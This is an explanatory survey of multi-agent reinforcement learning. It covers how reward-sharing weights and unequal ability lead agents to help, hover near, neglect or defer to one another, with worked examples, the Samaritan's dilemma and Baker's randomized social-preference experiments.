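# Helping and hierarchy among unequal learning agents that share rewards unevenly

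## Reward weights, unequal ability and what counts as emergent

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions based on its observations is called a policy. The goal of training is to raise the agent's return, the total reward it collects in an episode. Most researchers discount later rewards, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, with γ a little under 1.

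With a single agent in a fixed environment, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) point out in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that this definition no longer works with a second learner, because how well a policy does then depends on what the other agent does. Researchers instead use the term "best response" for the policy with the highest return given everyone else's policy. Because all the agents learn at once, each one's best response keeps changing. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) say in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that this often drives separately trained agents into greedy behaviour that leaves all of them worse off.

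One common remedy is to let each agent's reward include a share of what the others earn. If the agents also differ in ability, an able agent might learn to help a less able one, stay close to it without doing much, or ignore it.

### The weight matrix

Call what the environment pays agent i for its own results, before any sharing, its own reward, r_i. The reward it trains on, R_i, is a weighted sum:

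R_i = Σ_j w_ij r_j

The reward weight w_ij is how much agent j's own reward counts in the reward that agent i trains on. The weight matrix contains all these weights, with one row per learner. "Fast" and "slow" refer to the more and less able agents of a pair, whether they differ in speed, skill or access to resources. In each cell below, the first number is the weight on the fast agent's own reward and the second is the weight on the slow agent's.

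| | Selfish | Equal sharing | One-way sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent's row | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Slow agent's row | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Under one-way sharing, the fast agent gains half a point whenever the slow agent earns a point, but the slow agent gains nothing from the fast agent's success, so the matrix is asymmetric.

Multiplying a whole row by a positive number doesn't change that agent's best response, because every policy's expected return changes by the same factor. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this positive linear scaling. Only the ratio of an agent's weights therefore matters to its best policy. If the fast agent weights the slow agent's reward at 0.5 times its own, it does well to give up one unit of its own reward when that brings the slow agent more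 than two. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use this ratio to set the sharing in their experiments, from 20:1 in the agent's own favour down to 1:1.

That result is about the best policy, and real training may not reach it. Many algorithms add a small bonus for acting randomly, and if that bonus stays fixed, doubling all the rewards makes the final policy less random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that very large learning signals make updates too aggressive, while tiny ones make the updates vanish. The usual fix is to subtract the signals' mean and divide by their standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of scale. Without this step, an experimenter who raises the weight on the slow agent changes both that agent's relative importance and the scale of the learning signal.

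There are also two ways to share rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis let each agent keep its own reward in full and add some multiple of the others' average. The other way is to redistribute a fixed total, as in Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. There, agents sign a contract to hand over proportions of their future rewards, so whatever one gains from a transfer, another loses. Each column of the matrix w_ij then sums to 1.

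For two agents, the choice between adding and redistributing rewards often makes no difference to the best responses. The one-way matrix in the table becomes a redistribution if the slow agent hands over half of what it earns. The fast agent's row stays at 1, 0.5, and the slow agent's row shrinks to 0, 0.5, which keeps the same ratio as before. Redistribution fails if the fast agent must value the slow agent's reward as highly as its own with nothing flowing back, because the slow agent would have to give everything away. Its row would be 0, 0, leaving it no reward to learn from. Addition avoids this limit because the slow agent keeps its own reward.

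### One weight for a whole team

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, is an early large-scale case of reward sharing. Dota 2 teams have five characters, called heroes, and a copy of the same neural network controlled each one. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting named "team spirit", τ, which blends each hero's own reward with the team's mean r̄:

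R_i = (1 − τ) r_i + τ r̄

Under this formula, each hero's reward has a weight of 1 − 0.8τ on its own reward and 0.2τ on each team-mate's. At τ = 0.3 the weights are 0.76 and 0.06, a ratio of about thirteen to one. At τ = 1 all five weights are 0.2. Every hero had the same τ, so the weight matrix was always symmetric, and sharing redistributed the team's total reward without changing it.

Berner and colleagues ultimately cared only about τ = 1, since a team wins or loses together. They started at 0.3 and raised it during training to help with credit assignment, which means working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward. With full sharing, a hero receives a fifth of the reward for a kill on the far side of the map, and that reward looks the same as one earned by the hero's own actions. Lowering τ reduces this noise. In short comparison runs, τ = 0 learned fastest at first, but 0.3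 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The researchers expected 1.0 to do best later, but the comparison covers only early training. They also tried drawing τ at random from four values for each game, but dropped the idea after a short trial because it did not seem to help.

Even τ = 0 was not a fully selfish setting, because the heroes' own rewards overlapped. Every hero on the team received rewards for winning the game and destroying towers, whatever the value of τ.

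OpenAI varied the size of a single weight shared by all the heroes. The heroes differed in their powers, but nobody tested how those differences interact with team spirit. In its announcement, OpenAI (2018) reported that the system gave a lot of early gold and experience to "support" heroes, who usually get resources last on human teams. Reward sharing could explain this, but without a matching team trained at τ = 0, the explanation could equally be that these heroes are useful early in a game.

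Credit assignment also matters outside Dota. *LOD* (2025), a paper on agents with differing reward functions, describes it as identifying each agent's contribution to the team's success. An agent that cannot do this may start free riding, collecting a share of what others earn while contributing little. It may also fail to give help that would have increased its own reward. In one of the 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues, five agents could eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 split among everybody. Eating either colour made more of that colour grow, and in the long run green was the better choice even for a purely selfish agent. Because the reward from green came many steps later, a standard learning algorithm still settled on red unless the researchers introduced the players one at a time. A fast agent may therefore fail to help even when helping would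 have increased its own reward.

### Unequal weights and unequal ability

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sort the differences between agents into five types. Three cover ability in a broad sense: what an agent can observe, how its own state responds to events, and how its actions affect the rest of the world. A speed gap belongs to the second type, since the same command moves one agent further than the other. The other two types are differences in reward function and differences in policy. Experiments on helping are usually designed to explain differences in policy.

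Their formal test for different rewards is very easy to meet, because the two agents' rewards only have to differ in some situation. Even two ordinary selfish agents meet it, since only the one that eats the apple gets the point. A more useful check here is whether swapping the two agents' labels leaves the environment unchanged. If it does, *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts them as the same structural type. Two agents fail this check if sharing is one-way, even when they run at the same speed, or if their speeds differ, even when the weight matrix is symmetric.

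An experiment can vary reward weights or ability alone, and a finding about weights need not hold for ability. Suppose a fast agent with one-way weights ends up following a slow one. The cause might be the weights, the speed gap, or both together. Telling these apart requires testing all four combinations of equal and unequal weights with equal and unequal ability, which few researchers have done.

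Unequal behaviour also doesn't show that agents have unequal capabilities or reward weights. *On Symmetry* makes this point in general terms, and Willis and colleagues give an example from a game called Clean Up. Seven agents with identical capabilities and weights harvest apples, which grow only while the river is clean enough. In the run they recorded, after selfish training, three of the agents cleaned at the start of each episode and left to harvest as soon as apples appeared. After further training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its entire reward from its share of the others' harvest. Its role looks very much like a servant's, even though all seven agents had the same capabilities and weights.

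### Measuring help, hovering and neglect

The natural point of comparison for all three behaviours is the selfish baseline, in which the same agents are trained in the same environment with every weight on others' rewards set to zero. Most of the comparison relies on three quantities. The slow agent's gain is its return with sharing minus its return in the baseline. The fast agent's drop in return is its baseline return minus its return with sharing. Proximity is the fraction of time the fast agent spends within some set distance of the slow one.

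| | Slow agent's gain | Fast agent's cost | Time near the slow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | Clearly positive | Anything, including negative | Anything |
| Hovering | About zero most of the time | Usually positive | Well above baseline |
| Neglect | About zero | About zero | As in the baseline |

Helping here means behaviour by one agent that raises another's return above the selfish baseline. This definition ignores motive, which is an advantage because, as Villin and Dimitrakakis observe, the same action can come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. The cost column distinguishes help that lowers the fast agent's own return from help that is a by-product of something that benefits it anyway.

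An agent hovers when it stays close to another agent but does little or nothing for it most of the time. An agent that waits beside a slower one and steps in once an episode therefore both hovers and helps. An average over the whole episode would hide this, so the other agent's gain needs to be measured over shorter stretches. Proximity alone is also a poor measure of hovering. At one stage, OpenAI Five's heroes moved around as a group of five in a single lane of the map. They would have scored very high on closeness, but they were hardly hovering, because they were fighting every opponent they met.

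Neglect means acting as the selfish baseline would even though the other agent's reward carries some weight. If that weight is zero, the same behaviour is selfishness.

The returns have to come from each agent's own rewards, before sharing. If the fast agent earns 10 and the slow agent 4, one-way sharing at 0.5 raises the fast agent's training reward from 10 to 12 even if neither agent changes its behavior. The slow agent is also learning, so its return may rise because its own policy improved rather than because the fast agent helped. One way to check is to freeze the slow agent from the baseline and pair it with the fast agent trained under sharing.

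Results can also vary widely by chance between training runs. In a harvesting game with an agent's weight on itself set to 0.46, Willis and colleagues got an average group reward of 208 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 231. A single pair of runs at that setting would be almost no evidence of whether sharing had helped anyone.

### Is help emergent if the reward already counts the other agent?

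One could object that the fast agent's helping needs no explanation, because the designer made the slow agent's reward part of the fast agent's, so the fast agent is rewarded for helping.

The designer chose to make the slow agent's results count, so that part isn't emergent. But the weight only determines whose results matter, not what the fast agent does about them. With a weight of 0.5 on the slow agent, a fast agent might learn to fetch food for it, clear its path or guard it. If nothing the fast agent can do is worth the time, the same weight produces neglect. The outcome depends on the agents' abilities, the environment, what training happens to find, and whether the weight is past the threshold at which behaviour changes.

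Here, a behaviour is emergent if no reward term or hand-written rule specifies it or directly rewards it. It need not be surprising, and often someone could have predicted it with pencil and paper.

The full-time cleaner role counts as emergent because Clean Up rewards agents for apples and not for cleaning. The agents started from a policy that could already clean, so the role emerged but the skill did not. In Dota, creep blocking means standing in the way of one's own side's minor soldiers to slow their advance. OpenAI first trained an agent to do this with a dedicated reward. Later, a different model that a team member had left training over a holiday learned it without such a reward. Creep blocking was emergent only in the second case, so watching an agent play is not enough to tell whether a behaviour is emergent.

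A stricter test is to remove reward sharing after training. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents under randomly drawn weight matrices and then tested them with purely selfish weights. The agents still cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors, though their training reward had no term for reciprocity.

The reply fails when the reward directly encourages closeness or contact. If the fast agent gets a bonus for each second it spends beside the slow one, its hovering is designed rather than emergent. The same applies to penalties. After bunching emerged among the OpenAI Five heroes, the team assigned them to lanes at random and deducted 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. The spreading out that resulted was not emergent, because the penalty directly encouraged it.

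The incentive to help can also be hidden in the slow agent's own reward. If the environment rewards the slow agent for touching the fast one, any positive weight on the slow agent's reward gives the fast agent a share of it, and a fast agent that stays within reach is just collecting that share. The weight matrix would not show this, so one also has to read the definition of r.

The reply is weak when agents have few actions to choose from. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can only cooperate or defect, a weight large enough to make cooperation the better option largely determines the action. Agents have more to learn in training when the fast agent can affect the slow agent's return in more ways.

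## A worked example of one fast and one slow agent

Two agents, one fast and one slow, forage in the same field. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The fast agent has three policies. It can forage alone. It can stay near the slow agent, which leaves it less time to forage, and step in on the few occasions when the slow agent gets stuck. Or it can help fully, spending most of the episode bringing the slow agent food.

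| Fast agent's policy | Fast agent's own return | Slow agent's own return | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage alone | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Stay near | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Full help | 3 | 7 | 10 |

If the slow agent's reward carries some weight, the fast agent is neglecting the slow one when it forages alone. It is hovering when it stays near, because the slow agent's extra 2 in reward comes from a few short moments.

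### When the fast agent neglects, hovers or helps

The fast agent puts a weight of 1 on its own reward and w on the slow agent's. Without discounting, its training return is 6 + 2w if it forages alone, 5 + 4w if it stays near and 3 + 7w if it helps fully.

Staying near instead of foraging alone lowers the fast agent's reward by 1 and raises the slow agent's by 2, so it is worthwhile for the fast agent when 2w is more than 1. Moving from staying near to full help lowers the fast agent's reward by another 2 and raises the slow agent's by another 3, so it is worthwhile when 3w is more than 2. The fast agent therefore neglects the slow one when w is below 0.5, hovers when w is between 0.5 and 2/3, and helps when w is above 2/3.

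| | w = 0.3 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage alone | **6.6** | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Stay near | 6.2 | **7.4** | 8.2 |
| Full help | 5.1 | 7.2 | **8.6** |

Hovering's lead is largest at w = 0.6, where it is only 0.2, so a noisy training run could easily settle on one of the other policies.

Hovering is the best policy at some weights only because help has diminishing returns. The first unit the fast agent gives up brings the slow agent 2, and the next two bring 1.5 each. If hovering gave the slow agent 3.5 instead of 4, it would never be best, and the fast agent would switch straight from neglect to full help at w = 0.6. The same gradual increase in w could therefore produce a hovering stage in one environment and none in another.

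A low weight also reduces the team's output. The team could get 10, but it gets only 8 when the weight is below 0.5, and 9 when the weight is between 0.5 and 2/3 and the fast agent stays near. A weight of 1 makes the fast agent maximise the team total by definition, though here anything above 2/3 is enough. More weight isn't always better. If full help gave the slow agent only 5, staying near would be best for the team, but a fast agent with w above 2 would still give full help.

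The thresholds can be converted to the "team spirit" setting of OpenAI Five. With two agents, a team spirit of τ weights an agent's own reward by 1 − τ/2 and the other's by τ/2, so w = τ/(2 − τ). Hovering then starts at τ = 2/3 and full help at τ = 0.8.

Driving simulations show that reward weights can change what an agent does for another. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car has to merge onto a highway from a ramp and crashes if nobody lets it in. Autonomous cars trained without sympathy for other drivers didn't let it in. With a sympathetic reward, one car learned to slow down and then change lanes to open a gap. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021) reports that different levels of altruism lead to different behaviours. These results are evidence only about weights, not about differences in ability, because the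 helping car chose its speed.

### When the slow agent gives way

Rank depends on the opposite weight, v, which the slow agent puts on the fast agent's reward. Suppose both agents reach a patch of food that would yield 3 to the fast agent and 1 to the slow one. The slow agent gains 1 by eating and 3v by leaving the patch to the fast agent, so it gives way once v exceeds 1/3. The fast agent gains 3 by eating and only w by leaving, so it would give way only if w exceeded 3.

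If a patch instead yields 2 to whichever agent eats it, each agent gives way only if its weight on the other is above 1.

| | Each weights the other at 0.5 | Only the fast agent does | Only the slow agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch yields 3 or 1 | Slow agent gives way | Neither gives way | Slow agent gives way |
| Patch yields 2 or 2 | Neither gives way | Neither gives way | Neither gives way |

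In the left-hand column the weights are symmetric, and the difference in ability is enough to put one agent below the other. If the agents had equal ability, putting one below the other would take an asymmetric matrix with one weight above 1.

Help and deference come from different entries in the weight matrix, so the same pair of agents can show both. With w = 0.8 and v = 0.5, the fast agent spends most of its time feeding the slow one, and the slow agent steps aside whenever they meet at a patch. An observer would probably rank the two differently depending on whether they watched the feeding or the meetings at patches.

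A slow agent may also give way for purely selfish reasons. Suppose contesting the patch reduces its own reward by c and succeeds with probability p. The agent then gives way once v exceeds (p − c)/3p. If c = 0, the threshold is 1/3 for any p. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, it falls to 0.2, and once c exceeds p the agent gives way even with v = 0. Deference, like helping, should therefore be compared with what a purely selfish agent would do.

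Unequal ability can produce lopsided behaviour without any reward sharing. *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) solves a two-player game based on vampire bats, which share blood with roost-mates that failed to feed. In each round, one player gathers food and either splits it equally or keeps a larger share. A player that gets too little is exhausted and gathers nothing if its turn comes next. Each player maximises only its own discounted return.

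Suppose the stronger player gathers in 90% of rounds and a selfish player keeps three quarters of what it gathers. By the paper's formulas, both players are selfish if the discount factor is below about 0.56, and both split equally if it is above about 0.83. Between those values, the stronger player keeps three quarters while the weaker one splits equally on its rare turns. The weaker player does this because it depends mostly on what the stronger player leaves, so it needs that player to stay healthy enough to gather. If selfish players keep everything, they leave nothing for the other player and this range disappears.

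That result concerns ability alone, in a single pair of agents. The experiments on dominance address whether larger groups form stable rankings.

### When the slow agent stops working

So far the slow agent has kept foraging whatever the fast agent did. Now suppose that foraging alone brings it 2.5 in food and uses 0.5 in effort, for a net return of 2. The fast agent still adds 2 by staying near and 5 by helping fully, so the returns in the first table don't change.

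The slow agent does better to work than to idle when the fast agent forages alone or stays near. Idling gets it nothing in the first case, and 2 instead of 4 in the second. Under full help, idling would leave it with 5, but the fast agent can replace the missing 2.5 by giving up one more unit of its own. At w = 0.8, the extra 2.5 of food adds 2 to the fast agent's training return, so it does. The slow agent therefore gets 7.5 by idling and 7 by working.

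| Fast agent's policy | Returns if the slow agent works (fast, slow) | Returns if the slow agent idles (fast, slow) |
|---|---|---|
| Forage alone | 6, 2 | 6, 0 |
| Stay near | 5, 4 | 5, 2 |
| Full help | 3, 7 | 2, 7.5 |

Under full help, the slow agent eats 7.5 whether it works or idles, so any effort cost, however small, makes idling the better choice. When it idles, the team total drops from 10 to 9.5, and the fast agent bears the loss.

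The economist James Buchanan named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in a 1975 essay. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces his payoffs. The giver does best by helping a recipient who works, followed by helping one who doesn't, refusing one who does, and refusing one who doesn't. The fast agent's training returns at w = 0.8 follow the same order: 8.6, 8.0, 7.6 and 6.0. Helping is its best policy whatever the slow agent does, and the slow agent's best response to help is to idle.

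Buchanan also described a passive version, in which the recipient's behaviour prompts the help, and this version appears in the example at w = 0.6. If the slow agent works, the fast agent's best response is to stay near. If the slow agent idles, the fast agent gets 6.0 by foraging alone, 6.2 by staying near and 6.5 by helping fully, so it switches to full help. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which the fast agent stays near and the slow one works, and another in which the fast agent helps fully and the slow one idles. Sescon finds the same kind of pair in the passive dilemma and likens it to the Hawk-Dove game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Which outcome two learning agents reached would probably depend on what they happened to try early in training.

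The outcome also depends on who commits first. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, analyses the passive version and shows that a recipient who moves first gains by working less, because the donor then gives more. A donor who moves first can avoid this, provided the recipient's choices have no net effect on anyone else. In the example, the fast agent would have to commit to giving exactly 5. The slow agent would then get 7 for working and 5 for idling, so it would work.

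This is hard to stick to, because once the slow agent is idle, adding the extra food raises the fast agent's training return from 7.0 to 8.0, and training will push the fast agent to add it. Schmidtchen's *To Help or not to Help* calls the dilemma a time-inconsistency problem for a similar reason. Of the remedies the paper considers, including punishment in a repeated game, only handing the decision to someone else works.

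A higher weight on the slow agent makes the problem worse. Replacing the missing food is worth 2.5w − 1 to the fast agent, or 0.5 at w = 0.6 and 1.5 at w = 1. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* similarly finds, in its model, that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to hold back help. The damage can also be greater than in this example. Glazer and Kondo (2010) describe a case in which the prospect of aid reduces a poor person's effort so much that welfare is lower than if nobody were altruistic.

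The fast agent differs in one way from Buchanan's Samaritan, who gives in order to get the recipient to work and takes no satisfaction in the recipient's higher income, as an essay in ProMarket explains. The fast agent's reward counts the slow agent's income but has no term for the slow agent's effort. The slow agent's idleness is a problem for the fast agent only because replacing the missing food lowers the fast agent's reward. Without that loss, the fast agent's training return would rise to 9.0 when the slow agent stopped working.

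One way to keep the slow agent working is to give it a weight, v, on the fast agent's reward. Idling leaves the slow agent 0.5 better off and the fast agent 1 worse off, so the slow agent keeps working if v is above 0.5. Equal sharing meets this condition, but one-way sharing does not, because it leaves v at zero.

The other is to change the kind of help. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help substitutes for the recipient's effort, and gives the example of a farmer who works four hours a day. More food aid than the household needs might cut that to two hours, while equipment and training for unused land might raise it to eight. For the slow agent, food replaces its own foraging, whereas a cleared path is useful only if the agent walks down it.

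These results assume players who already know the payoffs, whereas a learning agent has to discover that idling is to its advantage. A later section covers an experiment in which a helped agent stopped acting, but the Samaritan's dilemma isn't the only possible explanation for that. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that agents often learn at different rates. In a simulated warehouse, an agent that learns to fill requests early can deliver all of them itself, which makes it harder for the others to learn. A slow agent there is idle because it never acquired the skill. One way to test for this is to remove the fast agent and continue training. A slow agent that had once foraged well should recover sooner than one that never learned.

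### Two causes of hovering

When w is between 0.5 and 2/3, hovering near the slow agent is a best response for the fast one. It stays close because the slow agent will sometimes need help, and it would arrive too late from the far side of the field. With a big enough speed advantage, it would stop hovering, because it could forage anywhere and still get back in time.

Hovering could also be a learning failure caused by poor credit assignment. If the fast agent often happened to be nearby when the slow one earned a point, the learning algorithm may credit the fast agent's presence for the point. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), a limited view of the surroundings makes credit assignment harder.

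The nearest evidence comes from research on "lazy agents", which contribute little to their team. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) suggest that laziness may have the same cause. They estimated whether each agent's observations were causally related to the team reward, and used this to detect and penalise lazy agents. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) measured how far each agent travelled and how many boxes it delivered in a warehouse task. Under ordinary independent training, one agent carried almost no boxes but still received the team reward. Both papers study inactivity under a team reward, so they make the learning failure plausible but don't show that it causes agents to stay close to each other.

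Three controls would help to separate the causes. Each requires training the agents again after the change.

| Control | If hovering is a best response | If training rewards mere presence |
|---|---|---|
| Set w to zero | It stops | It stops |
| Swap the speeds and keep the weights | It stops or weakens | It continues |
| Remove the occasions for help | It stops | It continues |

Setting w to zero rules out some other explanations, but it doesn't distinguish between the two causes. If the fast agent still stays close to the slow one, the weight isn't the reason. It may stay because the best food grows where the slow agent forages.

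Swapping the speeds makes the agent that puts weight on the other's reward the slower of the two. Its partner then rarely needs help, and the agent would struggle to reach it in time anyway, so it has little reason to stay close. If training rewards mere presence, the agent should still be drawn to its partner, perhaps even more strongly than before, because the partner now earns more. But the agent may be too slow to keep up, so the experimenter should check whether it keeps heading towards its partner as well as how close it gets.

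Removing the occasions for help is the cleanest of the three. In the example, the slow agent would never get stuck. Staying near then yields 5 for the fast agent and 2 for the slow one, and 5 + 2w is less than 6 + 2w at every weight, so staying near cannot be a best response. The slow agent should still earn about as much as it did in the baseline, because otherwise the fast agent's training reward also changes and the comparison is no longer clean.

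No published experiment appears to have applied all three controls to a hovering agent.

### Varying ability and weights together

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that crosses unequal speeds with unequal reward weights. The example suggests this gap is serious, because the effect of a reward weight depends on what an agent can use its speed to do.

Suppose the fast agent becomes twice as good at foraging but no better at helping. Its own returns double to 12, 10 and 6, while the slow agent still gets 2, 4 and 7. The fast agent now starts hovering at w = 1 and helping fully at w = 4/3. At w = 0.8, where the original agent helped fully, the faster one forages alone. If the extra speed also doubles what its help adds to the slow agent's returns, the slow agent gets 2, 6 and 12, and the thresholds return to 0.5 and 2/3. An experiment at a single weight could therefore show that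 speed reduces helping or has no effect on it, depending on the task.

The closest thing to a crossed experiment is in *Fairness over Equality* by Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), who trained ten agents to harvest apples that grow back only if enough are left unpicked. Agents could zap each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps, and five of them had a beam with a wider radius. Each agent's reward included a penalty for unequal earnings. In the modified version of the method, the penalty's weight was 1.5 times as large for the wide-beam agents (6 rather than 4 for one type of penalty, and 1.5 rather than 1 for another).

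Across ten training runs, selfish agents often zapped each other, and the wide-beam agents did so more effectively. The ordinary version of the first penalty raised returns and reduced conflict, but widened the gap between the two types of agent. The modified version removed that gap and led to less conflict.

This doesn't show what the unequal weights did, because Demir and colleagues also rescaled each agent's earnings to its own range and restricted agents to local information about each other. Any of the three changes could have closed the gap. The agents also differed in beam width rather than speed, and the weights applied to a fairness penalty rather than a share of another agent's reward. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with more influence should carry heavier social weights, but their settings don't always follow this. In a two-player coin game, one agent could make only its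 own coins appear for 25 steps by taking one of the other's, yet its weight was 8 and the ordinary agent's was 13.5.

Other experiments vary access to resources. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) had four agents harvest apples, two of which started near the trees and two farther away. When all four trained on the collective reward, the two that started nearer earned more. This is expected with equal weights, because the collective reward is the same whichever agent eats the apples. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), one agent starts in a polluted river and the other near apples that depend on clean water. When they could not share rewards, the pair earned very little. When each could learn to give the other a share of its reward, they split the work between them. Neither study combined unequal access with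 fixed, unequal weights.

Villin and Dimitrakakis instead held ability equal and varied the weights. In a simulated kitchen, they paired a chef that cared only about its own reward with an AI partner whose weight on the chef's reward they could adjust. The partner had to infer from demonstrations what the chef was rewarded for. With their method, the chef's return at each weight stayed close to what it would have been with a partner that knew the true rewards. With a rival method, raising the weight did not improve the chef's return and sometimes lowered it.

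## Training with random and unequal reward sharing

Baker's experiments at OpenAI are the fullest early test of asymmetric weights. All the agents had the same abilities, and their reward weights changed at random between episodes, a method Baker called randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP). Baker wanted agents that would cooperate with cooperators without letting defectors exploit them. Nobody can be sure how an agent that has met only cooperation in training will respond to defection.

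### Drawing the weights and hiding them

Before each episode, the training program splits the agents into groups, choosing at random among all possible sets of group sizes. Three agents form one group of three, a pair and a single agent, or three single agents, each a third of the time. Agents put no weight on the rewards of anyone outside their group. Inside a group, the program draws each weight uniformly between 0 and 1, including an agent's weight on its own reward, and then divides each row of the matrix by its sum.

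Suppose A and B form a pair and C is alone. If the program draws 0.6 and 0.3 for A's row and 0.9 and 0.3 for B's, the weight matrix becomes:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's row | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B's row | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C's row | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A weights B's reward half as much as its own, while B weights A's reward three times as much as its own. Dividing by the sum keeps the training rewards on a similar scale across episodes.

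Each agent sees only its own noisy copy of this matrix, which includes every agent's weights. For each agent and each entry, the program draws a noise level between 0 and a maximum, σ_max, and adds random noise of that size. The agent sees the noisy number and its own noise level, but not the other agents' noise levels. At a noise level of 0.5, B's weight of 0.75 on A could easily appear as 0.3 or 1.2. One agent can therefore have near-perfect information about a relationship while its partner has almost none. A reviewer of Baker's paper noted that the noisy rows no longer seem to sum to 1 and asked whether this biases the agents, a question the experiments don't settle.

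The tests after training used purely selfish weights. Baker also removed the noise, so the agents had exact information about these weights.

### Cooperation and punishment in the prisoner's dilemma

The simplest environment was a repeated prisoner's dilemma for two agents. Each got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the cooperator lost 2. After each round the game ended with probability 0.1, so it lasted ten rounds on average.

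With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 4. So an agent that weights its partner's reward at more than half its own does better to cooperate, even in a single round. In half of all training episodes, the two agents are in separate groups and so are purely selfish. In the other half, each agent's weights pass this threshold with probability 3/4, so an agent does better to cooperate unconditionally in three out of eight episodes overall.

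Baker's selfish baseline learned to always defect. The agents trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. To check whether a defector could exploit them, Baker paired them with one partner that always defected and another that always cooperated, for ten rounds each. Baker measured reciprocity as how many more times the agent defected against the first partner than against the second. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, would score 9. The RUSP agents punished the defector, and this behaviour was more stable when training included noise.

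The spread of the weights also mattered. Baker compared the uniform draws with "hard" preferences, where nearly every weight within a group was close to 1 before normalisation, so group members shared almost equally. Agents trained with hard preferences and no noise never became reciprocal, even though a single extra defection against the defector would have counted as reciprocity. This is probably because these agents always had exact information about whether their partner was a full teammate or a stranger, so they could cooperate with teammates and defect against strangers regardless of what either did.

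It is less obvious why agents with exact information that they are selfish keep cooperating. The same reviewer suggested that a selfish agent can't tell how uncertain its partner is. The partner may see it as a possible teammate, and will then keep cooperating if the agent does. As Baker notes, economists had already found a similar result in theory. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that players in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length will often cooperate if they are unsure of each other's payoffs, although they would always defect if they were certain.

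### Why the uncertainty has to be unequal

Baker then compared three versions of the training, all with a σ_max of 0.5, to test whether any noise would work or whether the agents needed different information.

| Noise levels | Noisy copies of the weights | With a copy of itself | With a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn separately | Different | Cooperates | Mostly punishes |
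| Shared | Different | Cooperates | Often keeps cooperating |
| Shared | Identical | Defects | Defects |

When both agents received identical copies, they ended up defecting against everyone. Neither had information the other lacked, so neither could learn about the weights by watching the other play.

In the middle row, the more interesting failure, agents with different but equally reliable noisy copies learned a kind of cooperation that is easy to exploit. Baker doesn't test why, but the payoffs may explain it. Averaged over all the random draws, an agent's weight is 0.75 on its own reward and 0.25 on its partner's. For an agent with no other information, cooperating gives up 0.75 × 2 and gains 0.25 × 4, a net loss of 0.5 per round, whereas a purely selfish agent loses 2. A badly informed agent therefore loses little by cooperating by default, and it recovers that loss if cooperating makes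 its partner about 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate in return. The selfish agent would need an increase of 50 points.

In the middle version, agents have no good reason to stop cooperating. If the noise levels are equal, a badly informed agent always has a badly informed partner, whose moves reveal little about the true weights. If the levels are drawn separately, it will often meet a well-informed partner whose lead is worth following. This would teach an agent to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

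The agents also needed variety in their opponents. In 10% of cases, the program replaced an agent with a version of itself from earlier in training. Without this, reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma was much less stable.

### Reputation among three agents

With three agents, Baker could test for indirect reciprocity, where an agent bases its behaviour on how its partner treated another agent. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. Games now lasted 20 rounds on average, and each agent had a random string of 16 numbers so that the others could identify it.

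In one test, the trained agent watched until the last round and then played a fixed partner for the first time. It defected much more often if the partner had always defected against the other agent than if the partner had always cooperated. Neither the selfish baseline nor agents trained without noise reciprocated. Noise was therefore necessary for reciprocity in this test, whereas in the two-player game it mainly made reciprocity faster and more stable.

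A harder test required longer memory. The trained agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent, then watched that agent play a constant defector, and finally played both. In some training runs it cooperated up to 60% more with the other trained agent than with the defector, though it was far from perfect. It favored that agent only if the training had included noise and a lot of play against older versions. The result is also harder to interpret than that of the first test, because the agent had already played one of its two partners and might have been returning that partner's earlier cooperation.

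### Forming teams and shutting others out

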